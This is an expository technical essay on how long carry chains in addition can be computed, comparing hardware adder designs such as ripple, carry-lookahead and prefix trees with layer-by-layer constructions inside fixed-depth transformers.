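# Long carry chains in fixed-depth transformers: what they can and cannot compute

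## Carry chains and the transformer forward pass

In column addition, two digits that sum to ten or more send a carry of 1 to the next column on the left. Most carries stop there, but if the digits in that column sum to nine, the carry makes that column carry too, and this can continue up the number. For example, 5555 + 4444 is 9999, with no carries. Raising the last digit of 4444 by one makes every column carry, and the answer becomes 10000, which has no digit in common with 9999.

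A transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, normally writes 10000 in reading order, starting with the 1. To choose 1 rather than 9 as the first digit, it has to take account of the units column, at the far end of both inputs. It has the same fixed number of layers to do this whether the numbers have four digits or four hundred. Designers of calculating machines have struggled with long carries since the nineteenth century, and their terms apply well to transformers.

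### What a column does to a carry

A column *generates* a carry if its digits sum to 10 or more, whether or not it receives a carry from the right. It *propagates* a carry if they sum to exactly 9, because an incoming carry raises the total to 10, and without one the column produces no carry. It *kills* a carry if they sum to 8 or less, since the total is at most 9 even with an incoming carry. The units column never receives a carry, so a sum of 9 there never produces one. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained small transformers to add and analyzed how they work internally. The paper uses the same three categories, with the label "uncertain" for a sum of 9.

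| 5555 + 4445 | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Column state | propagate | propagate | propagate | generate |
| Carry coming in | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Digit written | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The carry out of the thousands column supplies the leading 1. In 5555 + 4444, all four columns would propagate a carry, but no column generates one, so every digit of the sum is 9.

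A *carry chain* is a carry that starts in a generate column and passes through a run of propagate columns. Its length here is the number of propagate columns, so 5555 + 4445 has a chain of length 3. *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (Izsak and Pippenger, 2008) also counts the generating column, which would make the length 4. *Mathematical Modeling of General Inaccurate Adders* (Kedem and Muntimadugu, 2018) defines a chain by the columns that receive a carry, so two chains in the same sum never overlap.

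Kedem and Muntimadugu studied circuits whose output is read before the carries have finished travelling. The errors they describe have a recognisable pattern in decimal too. Suppose the carry in 5555 + 4445 gets through the tens column and is then lost. The hundreds and thousands columns write 9 instead of 0, and the answer is 9900, which is 100 too small. Quirke and colleagues report the same mistake in an earlier one-layer transformer, which answered 555 + 446 with 0901 instead of 1001.

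### How rare long chains are

Suppose the two digits in a column are uniformly random. Of the 100 equally likely pairs, ten sum to 9. The other ninety split evenly between sums above 9 and sums below 9, because replacing each digit *d* by 9 − *d* turns a sum of *s* into 18 − *s*. A random column therefore generates a carry with probability 0.45, propagates one with probability 0.10 and kills one with probability 0.45.

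Carries as such are common, then. The units column sends one out with probability 0.45, the tens column with probability 0.45 + 0.10 × 0.45 = 0.495, and further left the figure settles at one half. But a chain of length *k* or more needs a generate column and then *k* propagate columns in a row, which at any given place has probability 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ. For binary numbers Izsak and Pippenger multiply the number of places where a chain could sit by the chance of a chain at each, and the same count works in decimal. Two *n*-digit numbers offer *n* − *k* places, so the expected number of such chains is (*n* − *k*) × 0.45 × 0.1ᵏ. For ten-digit numbers:

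| Chain length at least | Expected number per sum | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.405 | two in every five sums |
| 3 | 0.00315 | one sum in 320 |
| 5 | 0.0000225 | one sum in 44,000 |
| 9 | 0.00000000045 | one sum in 2.2 billion |

The longest carry chain grows only logarithmically with the length of the numbers. The longest run of propagate columns behaves like the longest run of heads in *N* tosses of a biased coin, which is about log *N* / log(1/*p*) when heads has probability *p*, a standard result described in *Why should one expect to find long runs of (non)-Ramanujan primes?* (2012). Gordon, Schilling and Waterman (1986) worked out how the length varies around this value in *An Extreme Value Theory for Long Head Runs*. With *p* = 1/10, the formula gives log₁₀ *N*, so random numbers need about a thousand digits before a run of three is typical, and about a million before a run of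 six is. Only about half of all runs have a generate column beneath them (the others have a kill column), but halving the number of candidates shortens the expected longest chain by only log₁₀ 2, or 0.3 of a column.

Random testing is therefore a very weak check on how a model handles long chains. The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, and an entry must get at least 99 percent of 10,000 random pairs right. By the figures above, a model that failed on every chain of length 3 or more would get about 32 of those pairs wrong and pass easily. Four in five such test sets would contain no chain of length 5. The contest's checking program also runs ten edge cases, including the longest possible carry chains.

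The same gap between the typical sum and the worst one shaped early computers. In *Preliminary Discussion of the Logical Design of an Electronic Computing Instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946) planned a machine that added 40-digit binary numbers. A binary column propagates a carry half the time, so chains run longer than in decimal. The worst case takes 39 successive carries, and they thought it plainly inefficient to allow time for 39 on every addition. They proved that the longest carry sequence averages no more than log₂ *n*, about 5.3 for their machine, and gave the actual average as 4.62, counting the generating column. A designer could therefore speed up the carries, take advantage of the low average, or do both.

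A century earlier, Charles Babbage had sought a faster way to carry digits in the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he never completed. He drew up twenty or thirty schemes for passing carries along one after another, then decided he had exhausted the idea. In *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher* (1864), he wrote that what remained was "teaching the Engine to foresee and then to act upon that foresight". By his account, the resulting mechanism made all the carries in one unit of time, however many digits the numbers had.

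### Inside a forward pass

A transformer reads text as a sequence of units called *tokens*. With one token per digit, the prompt "5555+4445=" has ten tokens. The openly available language models Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B split numbers this way, while Llama 3 8B usually puts three digits in a token. Adding numbers split into three-digit tokens amounts to adding in base 1000, if the groups in the two numbers line up. A column then propagates a carry when its two groups sum to 999, which happens for one in a thousand random pairs.

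*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions of the steps that follow. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so that a 5 in the thousands place and a 5 in the tens place have different vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of *layers*. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, and each part adds its result to the vector already at a position, so earlier information can remain alongside the new.

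*Attention* moves information between positions. The network computes a query, a key and a value from the current vector at each position. The score between positions *i* and *j* is the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Softmax converts the scores for position *i* into positive weights that sum to 1, and position *i* receives the weighted average of all the values. Position *i* in effect copies from a single position when one score is far above the rest, and receives a plain average when the scores are equal.

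The *feed-forward block* acts on each position separately. It applies a linear map to the position's vector, replaces negative values with zero (an operation called ReLU), and applies a second linear map. This is enough for small decisions, such as detecting a generate column. For a whole-number column sum *s*, ReLU(*s* − 9) − ReLU(*s* − 10) equals 0 when *s* is 9 or less and 1 when *s* is 10 or more.

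Language models also apply a *causal mask*, which sets the score of every later position to minus infinity. Those positions then get zero weight, so each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. Each run is called a *forward pass* and yields one new token.

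The depth of a computation is the number of steps that must happen one after another. In a forward pass, the number of layers determines the depth. OLMo 7B has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80. *Fixed depth* means that this number does not change with the input. Longer inputs take up more positions, but each layer processes all of them in parallel. At one position per digit, two four-digit numbers with a plus and an equals sign take up 10 positions, and two 400-digit numbers take up 802. The longer sum takes far more computation but no more consecutive steps. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) contrast fixed depth with transformers that repeat a block of layers more often as the input grows, about log *n* times for *n* tokens. They also point out that the known limits on fixed depth concern inputs of unlimited length, so a network that must eventually fail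 on a problem may still solve it for every input up to some large length.

Long carries are hard for such a network because a position cannot use a result that another position is still computing in the same layer. Distance is not the difficulty, since the position after the equals sign can read the units column in one layer as easily as the thousands column. A network that carried as schoolchildren do, using one layer for each column the carry crosses, would run out of layers at a chain about as long as the network is deep. Handling longer chains requires something closer to Babbage's method of anticipating carries, and hardware designers have since worked out several ways to do this.

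An ordinary transformer also can't benefit from carry chains being short on average. In *Addition in log2 n + O(1) Steps on Average*, Beigel, Gasarch and colleagues analyse a binary addition procedure that repeats one simple step until no carries remain. It takes about log₂ *n* steps on average and around *n* in the worst case, so a machine that can stop when it finishes usually saves many steps. A transformer applies the same layers to 1111 + 2222, which has no carries, as to 5555 + 4445, which carries at every digit. If a chain needs more steps than the layers provide, the network still outputs a token.

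### Three jobs, and the order of writing

To add two numbers, a transformer has to pair the digits in each column, determine each column's state, and work out which columns receive a carry. Papailiopoulos divides the work in much the same way. He assigns the pairing to attention, the arithmetic on each pair to the feed-forward blocks, and the carrying to the token-by-token generation of the answer. The first two tasks are local. In the prompt above, the thousands digit of 4445 sits five positions after the thousands digit of 5555, and the offset is the same for every other column, so attention can match digits by position. Each column's state then depends only on its two digits.

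The third job is harder when the answer is written in ordinary notation, because the model writes digits from left to right while carries move from right to left. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, trace the addition errors of several language models to this mismatch. In their example, 147 + 255, the hundreds digits sum to 3, so the answer starts with 3 or 4. The tens digits sum to 9, so the first digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. They do (7 + 5 = 12), and the answer is 402. Baeumel and colleagues found that Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B behaved much as if they looked one column ahead and guessed when that column summed to 9. The paper estimates that this shortcut gets the first digit right 97.4 percent of the time, close to the two models' scores of between 94.6 and 98.0 percent. However, that estimate treats the nineteen possible column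 sums as equally likely. One random column in ten sums to 9, so the shortcut should be right 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95 percent of the time, and the match is looser than the paper's estimate suggests. The stronger evidence is that the models' errors clustered in sums whose tens digits added to 9.

In 5555 + 4445, the thousands, hundreds and tens columns all propagate a carry, so the first token of the answer is 1 or 9 depending on the units. Looking ahead one, two or three columns from the answer's leading digit is therefore not enough to determine it. Quirke and colleagues make the same point with 555 + 448 = 1003, where the carry must travel from the rightmost column to the leftmost within a single forward pass.

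After that, the network can use the digits already written. The leading 1 implies that the thousands column overflowed. That column can only propagate a carry, so it must have received one, and its digit must be 0. That 0 implies that the hundreds column overflowed too, and the same inference gives the next two digits. The network therefore has to resolve each chain from scratch only once, at the digit where the carry lands, which in ordinary notation is always the first of the chain's digits to be written. For 10000, a single forward pass has to compute the leading 1. Papailiopoulos's claim that token-by-token writing can do the carrying holds for the digits that follow, or for the whole answer if the model writes the units digit first.

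## Carry strategies from hardware adders

An adding circuit has the same problem as the forward pass that writes the leading 1 of 10000. It receives all the digits at once and must produce the last carry within a number of steps fixed in advance. Circuit designers have several strategies for this, each of which shortens the longest path through the circuit but has a drawback elsewhere.

A circuit consists of *gates*, which compute simple functions such as AND and OR. Its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. A gate's *fan-in* is its number of inputs, and its *fan-out* is the number of other gates that read its output. High fan-in and high fan-out slow real gates down, so *Binary Adder Circuits of Asymptotically Minimum Depth, Linear Size, and Fan-Out Two* (Held and Spirkl, 2018) limits both to two.

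Hardware adds in binary, where 1 + 1 generates a carry and 1 + 0 propagates an incoming one. The base matters only when the circuit determines a column's state from its two digits and when it computes the final digit. The carry logic between these steps is the same in decimal.

### From single columns to blocks

Number the columns from 1 at the units end. Let *g* be 1 for a column that generates a carry and *p* be 1 for a column that propagates one. Both are 0 for a column that kills. The carry out of column *i* is then

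cᵢ = gᵢ or (pᵢ and cᵢ₋₁), with c₀ = 0.

A *ripple-carry* adder computes this one column at a time. Harris (1997, *Lecture 12*) calls it the simplest of the many ways to build an adder. It needs about five two-input gates per column, and no output has to feed more than two gates. But the carry passes through an AND and an OR in every column after the first, so Held and Spirkl give the depth as 2(*n* − 1) for *n* columns, or 126 gates in sequence for 64 columns.

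A *carry-skip* adder groups the columns into blocks and gives each block a bypass. If every column in a block propagates, the outgoing carry equals the incoming one, and the bypass forwards it directly. Otherwise, the outgoing carry doesn't depend on the incoming one, so the block can compute it without waiting for it. The slowest carry starts at the bottom of the first block, ripples through that block, skips the middle blocks and ripples through the last. With 64 columns in blocks of eight, this takes 8 + 6 + 8 = 22 steps instead of 64. The best block size and the number of steps both grow with the square root of *n*. Each block needs only a switch and an eight-input AND, or a small tree of narrower ones, as extra hardware. The carry entering a block now feeds three gates instead of two.

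In a *carry-select* adder, each block computes two answers in advance, one for each possible incoming carry. Take 5555 + 4445 in blocks of two columns. The lower block computes 55 + 45 = 100, writes 00 and sends out a carry. Meanwhile, the upper block computes 55 + 44 = 99 without a carry and 55 + 44 + 1 = 100 with one. When the carry arrives, the upper block selects the second answer, and the sum is 10000. With eight blocks of eight columns, the first block takes 8 steps and seven selections follow, for a total of 15 steps. This needs nearly twice the adding hardware. The gates can stay small, but fan-out rises to nine because a single carry switches all eight digits of a block and the block's outgoing carry.

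A block affects the higher columns only through its outgoing carry, which can depend on whether the incoming carry is 0 or 1. The block kills a carry if the outgoing carry is 0 in both cases, generates one if it is 1 in both cases, and propagates if the outgoing carry matches the incoming one. So a block of any length has one of the same three states as a single column.

### The carry operator

Suppose a block has the pair (*g*, *p*) and the block immediately to its right has the pair (*g′*, *p′*). Together they generate a carry if the higher block does, or if the lower block does and the higher one propagates it. They propagate a carry only if both blocks do. The *carry operator*, which Brent and Kung (1982), in *A Regular Layout for Parallel Adders*, write in this form, merges the two pairs accordingly:

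(g, p) ∘ (g′, p′) = (g or (p and g′), p and p′)

The higher block determines the result unless it propagates, in which case the lower block does. The order therefore matters. With the higher block written on the left, generate ∘ kill is generate, while kill ∘ generate is kill.

Merging all the columns from *i* down to 1 gives a pair whose *g* is the carry out of column *i*. Brent and Kung prove this by induction. It holds for column 1 because no carry enters, so c₁ = g₁. If it holds for the columns from *i* − 1 down, then merging column *i* with them gives a pair whose *g* is gᵢ or (pᵢ and cᵢ₋₁), which is the ripple formula for cᵢ.

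The operator is also *associative*, which means that three neighbouring blocks give the same result whichever pair merges first. Number the blocks 3, 2, 1 from the highest down. Merging the upper two first gives

(g₃ or (p₃ and g₂) or (p₃ and p₂ and g₁), p₃ and p₂ and p₁).

Merging the lower two first gives

(g₃ or (p₃ and (g₂ or (p₂ and g₁))), p₃ and p₂ and p₁).

AND distributes over OR, just as multiplication distributes over addition, so multiplying out the inner bracket of the second expression gives the first. You can also see this without algebra, because in either order the highest block that does not propagate determines the carry.

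Repeating this three-block step can turn any bracketing of a longer sequence into any other. A circuit may therefore merge neighbouring blocks in whatever order is fastest, as long as it never swaps them. Eight columns can be bracketed in 429 ways. The ripple adder's bracketing takes seven levels because each merge depends on the one before it, while a balanced tree takes three.

The merges in an adder can be arranged in so many ways that choosing an arrangement becomes a search problem. Zuo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *PrefixAgent* that a 16-bit adder has about 10⁴⁸ possible arrangements. They fine-tuned a language model to improve designs of up to 64 bits. The model starts from the ripple arrangement and applies associativity to regroup two blocks at a time.

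### Eight columns by hand

An adder needs the carry out of every column, so it has to merge column 1 alone, columns 2 to 1, columns 3 to 1 and so on up to the top. Computing all of these results is a *prefix computation*. Here is one for 42761583 + 53238464, with G for generate, P for propagate and K for kill:

| Column | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4+5 | 2+3 | 7+2 | 6+3 | 1+8 | 5+4 | 8+6 | 3+4 |
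| Column state | P | K | P | P | P | P | G | K |
| After level 1 | K | K | P | P | P | P | G | K |
| After level 2 | K | K | P | P | G | G | G | K |
| After level 3 | K | K | G | G | G | G | G | K |
| Carry coming in | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| Digit written | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

At level 1, each even-numbered column merges with its right-hand neighbour. Column 8 becomes K because P ∘ K = K, and column 2 stays G.

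At level 2, columns 3 and 4 each merge with the block of columns 2 to 1. Both were P, so both take that block's value, G. Columns 7 and 8 merge with the block of columns 6 to 5 and stay K.

At level 3, columns 5 to 8 merge with the block of columns 1 to 4, which is now G. Columns 5 and 6 become G, and columns 7 and 8 stay K.

Each entry in the last row of states covers all the columns from its own down to the units, so a G means that the column sends out a carry. A P in that row would mean no carry, since nothing enters at the units. The carry from column 2 crosses four propagate columns and reaches column 7, and the sum is 96000047. The circuit used twelve merges in three levels, and it would use three levels for any other eight-column sum, however long the carry chain.

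### Three trees at 64 columns

Sklansky published this tree in 1960. Carry-select turns into it when the blocks double in size at each level. The tree's weakness is its high fan-out. At level 3, four columns read the result at column 4. At the last level of a 64-column adder, 32 columns read a single result, which is also an output of the adder, so the fan-out is 33.

In Kogge and Stone's 1973 design, each result feeds at most two merges. Each column merges its result with that of the column one place to its right, then two places, then four, and so on. However, almost every column works at every level, and the last level needs 32 long parallel wires.

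Brent and Kung's tree merges the columns into pairs, fours, eights and so on up to the top, then works back down to fill in the carries it skipped. This takes the fewest merges but nearly twice as many levels as the shallowest trees.

Wang, Deb and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Toffoli-Depth Quantum Adder*, list the number of merges as (*n*/2) log₂ *n* for Sklansky, *n* log₂(*n*/2) + 1 for Kogge–Stone and 2*n* − log₂ *n* − 2 for Brent–Kung. At 64 columns:

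| Design | Levels | Merges | Largest fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple | 63 | 63 | 2 |
| Sklansky | 6 | 192 | 33 |
| Kogge–Stone | 6 | 321 | 2 |
| Brent–Kung | 10 | 120 | 2, with repeaters |

Held and Spirkl's formulas give slightly different figures. Their size for Kogge–Stone is 352 at 64 columns because it includes 31 repeaters, which pass a value on unchanged. They also give Brent–Kung 11 levels. The original layout has 11 rows at this size, but the first row of merges on the way down doesn't use the result of the top row, so the two can run at the same time. The longest path therefore has 10 merges.

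A designer can reduce levels and merges together only so far. By a theorem of Snir that Zuo and colleagues use, they add up to at least 2*n* − 2, or 126 at 64 columns. Ripple meets this bound exactly, with 63 levels and 63 merges, and Brent–Kung comes close with a total of 130. A six-level tree therefore needs at least 120 merges.

Brent and Kung responded to a complaint that lookahead schemes added a lot of complexity for little speed. They counted 24 gate delays for a 64-bit addition with their regular layout, compared with 127 for a ripple-carry adder. Finding the column states takes one delay, each of the 11 rows takes two, and writing the digits takes one.

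Outside ordinary chips, other constraints can decide the choice of adder design. In *FESC*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) run a language model on encrypted documents. Each merge on encrypted numbers takes a lot of computation, so they use Brent–Kung. Their merge rule has the same form as the carry operator, with multiplication and addition in place of AND and OR. Quantum circuits have a problem with fan-out because they can't copy a quantum bit for several merges to use, so earlier quantum adders mostly used Brent–Kung. Wang and colleagues found a way to supply the repeated values to a Sklansky tree, which cut the main measure of depth from about 2 log₂ *n* to about log₂ *n*.

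### Fan-in decides the depth

The number of levels in all three trees grows with log *n*, which is unavoidable with small gates. The output of a two-input gate depends on at most two signals, so the output of *d* levels of these gates depends on at most 2ᵈ. The top carry of *n* columns depends on 2*n* − 1 signals: every *g* and every *p* except p₁, which has no effect because no carry enters the units column. For 64 columns, that is 127 signals. Six levels can reach only 64 of them, so the circuit needs at least seven. Held and Spirkl give the general bound as log₂ *n* + 1. In a shallower circuit, the output could not depend on every column, so the circuit could not distinguish some pairs of sums, such as 5555 + 4444 and 5555 + 4445.

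Each merge contains an AND followed by an OR, so the six levels of Kogge–Stone are 12 gates deep, well above the minimum of seven. Held and Spirkl's own adder closes most of this gap for very long numbers while keeping fan-out at two. By their figures, though, the faster version of the design does not match Kogge–Stone until 512 columns, and at 2,048 columns it is 21 gates deep compared with Kogge–Stone's 22.

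Wider gates lower the bound, and with unlimited fan-in it disappears. *Carry-lookahead* takes advantage of this. Substituting the ripple formula into itself until no carry is left on the right-hand side gives, for four columns,

c₄ = g₄ or (p₄ and g₃) or (p₄ and p₃ and g₂) or (p₄ and p₃ and p₂ and g₁).

Each term after the first stands for one possible carry chain. The last term is true for 5555 + 4445, while no term is true for 5555 + 4444. No term depends on another, so one level of AND gates can evaluate them all and a single OR can combine them. Once the column states are known, the depth is two for any number of columns. This formula places addition in AC0, the class of problems that constant-depth, polynomial-size circuits with such gates can solve.

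The formula achieves its small depth by using many gates, wide gates, and signals that feed many gates. Computing all 64 carries this way takes 2,016 AND gates and 63 OR gates. The widest gates have 64 inputs, and the propagate signal of column 33 feeds 1,024 gates. On a chip with only two-input gates, a 64-input AND takes six levels and the OR takes six more, for a total depth of 12, the same as Kogge–Stone.

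Practical lookahead adders therefore apply the formula to small groups. In *VLSI Arithmetic*, Oklobdzija counts three gate delays for the carry out of a group of four columns, compared with eight for ripple. For sixteen columns, ripple takes 32 gate delays and lookahead takes five, because each of the four groups has its own state and the same formula merges those states. In this sense, flat lookahead and prefix trees are the same design with different fan-ins. For 64 columns, merging blocks two at a time takes six levels, merging them eight at a time takes two, and merging all 64 at once takes one.

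### Postponing the carry

A *carry-save* adder leaves the carry unresolved. One way to do this in decimal is to let each digit of a running total go up to 10 instead of 9. Each column adds the new digit to its stored one, for a sum of at most 19. It keeps the last digit of that sum and sends any carry one column to the left. That column adds the carry to the digit it kept, and the carry goes no further.

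In this form, 5555 + 4445 gives 9|9|10|0, which stands for 9000 + 900 + 100 + 0 = 10000. Adding 1 to the result gives 9|10|0|1, or 10001. Each addition has constant depth even with small gates. Multipliers use this method because they must add many rows of digits and can save the carries each time, then resolve them once at the end.

The digits are *redundant*, meaning that the same number can be written in several ways. For example, 9|9|10|0 and 1|0|0|0|0 are both ten thousand. The top digits of the saved form therefore don't show whether the total has reached 10,000, since 9|9|9|9 also begins with 9|9. Converting 9|9|10|0 to ordinary digits means adding 9900 and 100, which has its own carry chain. A last stage of the circuit or the person reading the answer still has to resolve it.

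### What a transformer would spend

Some of these drawbacks matter much less in a transformer. Any number of positions can attend to the same position, so Sklansky's high fan-out is no obstacle. Each layer runs at every position anyway, so using Brent–Kung, which needs 201 fewer merges than Kogge–Stone, would not reduce computation, while its four extra levels could require four more layers. If one layer could do the work of one level, the 32 layers of OLMo 7B could handle about 32 columns with a ripple design and 2³² columns (more than four billion) with a Sklansky tree.

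| Strategy | What grows with the number of columns | What a transformer would spend |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple | steps, in proportion to *n* | a layer or an output token for each column |
| Carry-skip | steps, as √*n* | layers |
| Carry-select | steps, as √*n*, with two answers per block | layers, and width for the second answer |
| Prefix tree | levels, as log *n* | layers |
| Flat lookahead | fan-in, in proportion to *n* | precision |
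| Carry-save | nothing until the conversion | output tokens, if the model converts the digits itself |

Width here means the length of the vector at each position. Precision matters because a single generate column changes an equal-weight average over *n* columns by only 1/*n*, so the network needs to store its numbers with enough bits to represent that difference.

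## Building each strategy from attention layers

One transformer layer can do the work of one level of an adder circuit. Attention fetches the state of a lower block of columns, and the feed-forward block merges it with the state already at that position. If each position stores *g* and *p* as 0 or 1, and primes mark the lower block, the carry operator becomes

new g = g + ReLU(p + g′ − 1)

new p = ReLU(p + p′ − 1)

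Each ReLU acts as an AND gate, since it equals 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.

Before any merging, a layer has to pair the digits of the two numbers using the fixed offset between them. *Position Coupling* (Yun, 2024) makes this easier by giving both digits of a column the same position label, and proves that a single layer can then add numbers whose length grows exponentially with the size of its vectors. The feed-forward block then computes *g* from the column sum *s* with the two-ReLU formula for detecting a generate column. For *p* it needs three ReLUs: ReLU(*s* − 8) − 2 ReLU(*s* − 9) + ReLU(*s* − 10) equals 1 when *s* = 9 and 0 at every other whole number.

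The causal mask restricts where the merging can happen. The constructions below assume that the prompt writes both numbers with the units digit first, so each column's position in the second number comes after all the lower columns and can collect their states. The answer can still begin with its leading digit, which makes its first token depend on the whole chain. In ordinary notation, the lower columns come later, where a column's position can't attend to them. But the carry operator is associative, so the merging can also run from the top column down. The units position then ends up with the state of the whole sum, which determines the leading digit.

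### Ripple through layers

Start each column's carry at 1 if the column generates and at 0 otherwise. In every layer, each column attends to the column below it, and a propagate column copies the carry it finds there. For 5555 + 4445, the carries out of the four columns develop like this:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pairing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
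| After layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After layer 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A chain of length *L* takes *L* layers, plus the pairing layer and a last layer in which the answer position reads the carry, so a 32-layer model could handle chains of up to 30.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses the same scheme as its baseline. The paper studies machines with a fixed set of states, in which each input symbol moves the machine from one state to another. The carry is such a machine, with 0 and 1 as its states and the columns as its input. A transformer can imitate any of these machines with one layer per symbol.

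A layer could also process several symbols at once, but the obvious way is to tabulate every combination, and the table grows exponentially with the number of columns per layer. For 100 columns in ten layers, each layer would need a table of 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of column states. A carry-skip adder avoids such a table because it summarises a block by its state.

### Prefix doubling

Prefix doubling uses the same summaries at every level, following the pattern of the Kogge-Stone adder. In layer *k*, each column attends to the column 2ᵏ⁻¹ places below it and merges the two states with the formulas above. If there is no such column, it keeps its state. The columns of 5555 + 4445 start as P P P G. They become P P G G after one layer and G G G G after two, one layer sooner than with ripple.

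After *k* layers, each column holds the merged state of a block of 2ᵏ columns, including itself. This block can span a generate column and a chain of 2ᵏ − 1 propagate columns. Ten columns therefore need 4 layers, 100 need 7 and 1,000 need 10, not counting the pairing layer. A transformer needs nothing extra to replace the long wires of the hardware version, because one head in each layer can attend a fixed distance back.

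Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every machine of the kind they study. Each position stores a rule for what happens to any starting state, and the layers combine these rules in pairs, then fours, then eights. For the carry, these rules are the three column states. The depth grows with the logarithm of the input length, while the vector size depends only on the number of states.

With ordinary notation, the top-down merges produce blocks of 1, 2, 4 or 8 columns, but the digit after the leading one may need the state of the lowest five. Merging two overlapping blocks, columns 5 to 2 and columns 4 to 1, gives that state. If the upper block generates or kills, it decides the result. If it propagates, columns 4 to 2 all propagate, so the lower block has the same state as column 1. Two such blocks can cover any run of lower columns, so one extra layer is enough, provided that each position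 keeps its states from all earlier levels.

Doubling relies on precise attention. With 1,000 columns, the last layer has to attend to the column 512 places away and not to its neighbours. The proof by Liu and colleagues approximates hard attention with softmax heads that put nearly all their weight on one position. Small attention errors don't have to build up over ten layers, because each feed-forward block can round its result back to 0 or 1.

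### Direct lookup

The carry out of a column depends only on the state of the nearest column, at or below it, that does not propagate. One attention head can find that column at any distance and copy its state, so the network doesn't have to follow the chain column by column.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) study this operation in isolation in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*. Their flip-flop is a one-bit memory with instructions to write a bit, ignore a bit or read the last bit written. A generate column corresponds to writing 1, a kill column to writing 0, a propagate column to ignoring, and the column that needs the carry to reading. They point out that one head can do this lookup, but the transformers they trained sometimes got it wrong.

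Softmax sets the limit on chain length. The derivation here is an original calculation, not a published result. Let a column's score fall by *m* for every place of distance, and by a further *B* if the column propagates. With a chain of length *L*, the generate column at its foot has a score of −*mL*, and the nearest propagate column has a score of −*B*. The generate column scores higher only if

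L < B/m.

With *m* = 3 and *B* = 60, the chain must be shorter than 20. The failure is abrupt. In the worst case, where all the columns below the generate column also write to the memory, its share of the attention is:

| Chain length | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the generate column | 95% | 91% | 48% | 5% |

A smaller *m* would allow longer chains, but making it too small can produce the wrong carry. Suppose the head copies +1 from a generate column, −1 from a kill column and 0 from a propagate column. The columns below the deciding one also receive weight, each e⁻ᵐ times as much as the column above it. If *m* is less than ln 2, or about 0.69, a long run of kill columns can outweigh a generate column above them. So a penalty of 60 can't support chains much longer than 86 columns, and doubling the range requires doubling the penalty.

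Liu and colleagues prove a related limit in the flip-flop paper. If the weights have a fixed size, softmax spreads its attention over more positions as the input grows, and eventually can't single one out. Hard attention would avoid this dilution, but they show that in a one-layer model with simple position labels, it can attend entirely to the wrong position unless the weight matrices meet an exact orthogonality condition.

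### Place-value comparison

The network can also compute carries from the column sums without classifying them. In 5555 + 4445, the thousands column receives a carry because 555 + 445 is at least 1000. A head can make this comparison if its attention weights fall tenfold with each column. ALiBi, a position scheme that lowers the attention score by a fixed amount for each token of distance, can produce these weights. Setting that amount to ln 10, about 2.3, divides the weight by ten with each token.

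The three lower columns have sums of 9, 9 and 10. With weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the total is 9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 10, so there is a carry. In 5555 + 4444, the total is 9 + 0.9 + 0.09 = 9.99, so there is no carry. Softmax divides both totals by 1.11, the sum of the weights, so the threshold must be divided by 1.11 too. A pair of ReLUs then turns the total into 0 or 1, with a slope steep enough to go from 0 to 1 within a gap of 0.01.

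The gap shrinks by a factor of ten for each additional column, so a chain of length *L* leaves a gap of about 10⁻ᴸ. A second original calculation gives the longest chain each number format can handle. The 32-bit format float32 has 24 significant bits and can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216. It distinguishes 9,999,999 from 10,000,000, but not 99,999,999 from 100,000,000, so its limit is seven columns. Float64 has 53 significant bits, enough for fifteen columns. Many language models run in bfloat16, which has eight significant bits, enough for only two. These are best cases, because they leave out rounding in the attention weights. The gap can also be narrower than the chain length suggests. A column with a sum of 8 that receives a carry produces a 9, which brings the total close to the threshold even though the column isn't part of a chain.

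Much of that precision is unnecessary, because the carry depends only on the column states. A generate column can count as 2, a propagate column as 1 and a kill column as 0, with the weight halving at each column to the right instead of being divided by ten. A carry occurs when the total is at least 2. For the lower columns of 5555 + 4445, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 2/4 = 2, and for 5555 + 4444 it is 1.75. With these weights, float32 can handle about 24 columns and float64 about 53.

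| Needed for the longest possible chain | 10 columns | 100 columns | 1,000 columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripple: layers | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Prefix doubling: layers | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Direct lookup with *m* = 3: penalty above | 27 | 297 | 2,997 |
| Place value on digit sums: significant bits | 34 | 333 | 3,322 |
| Place value on column states: significant bits | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

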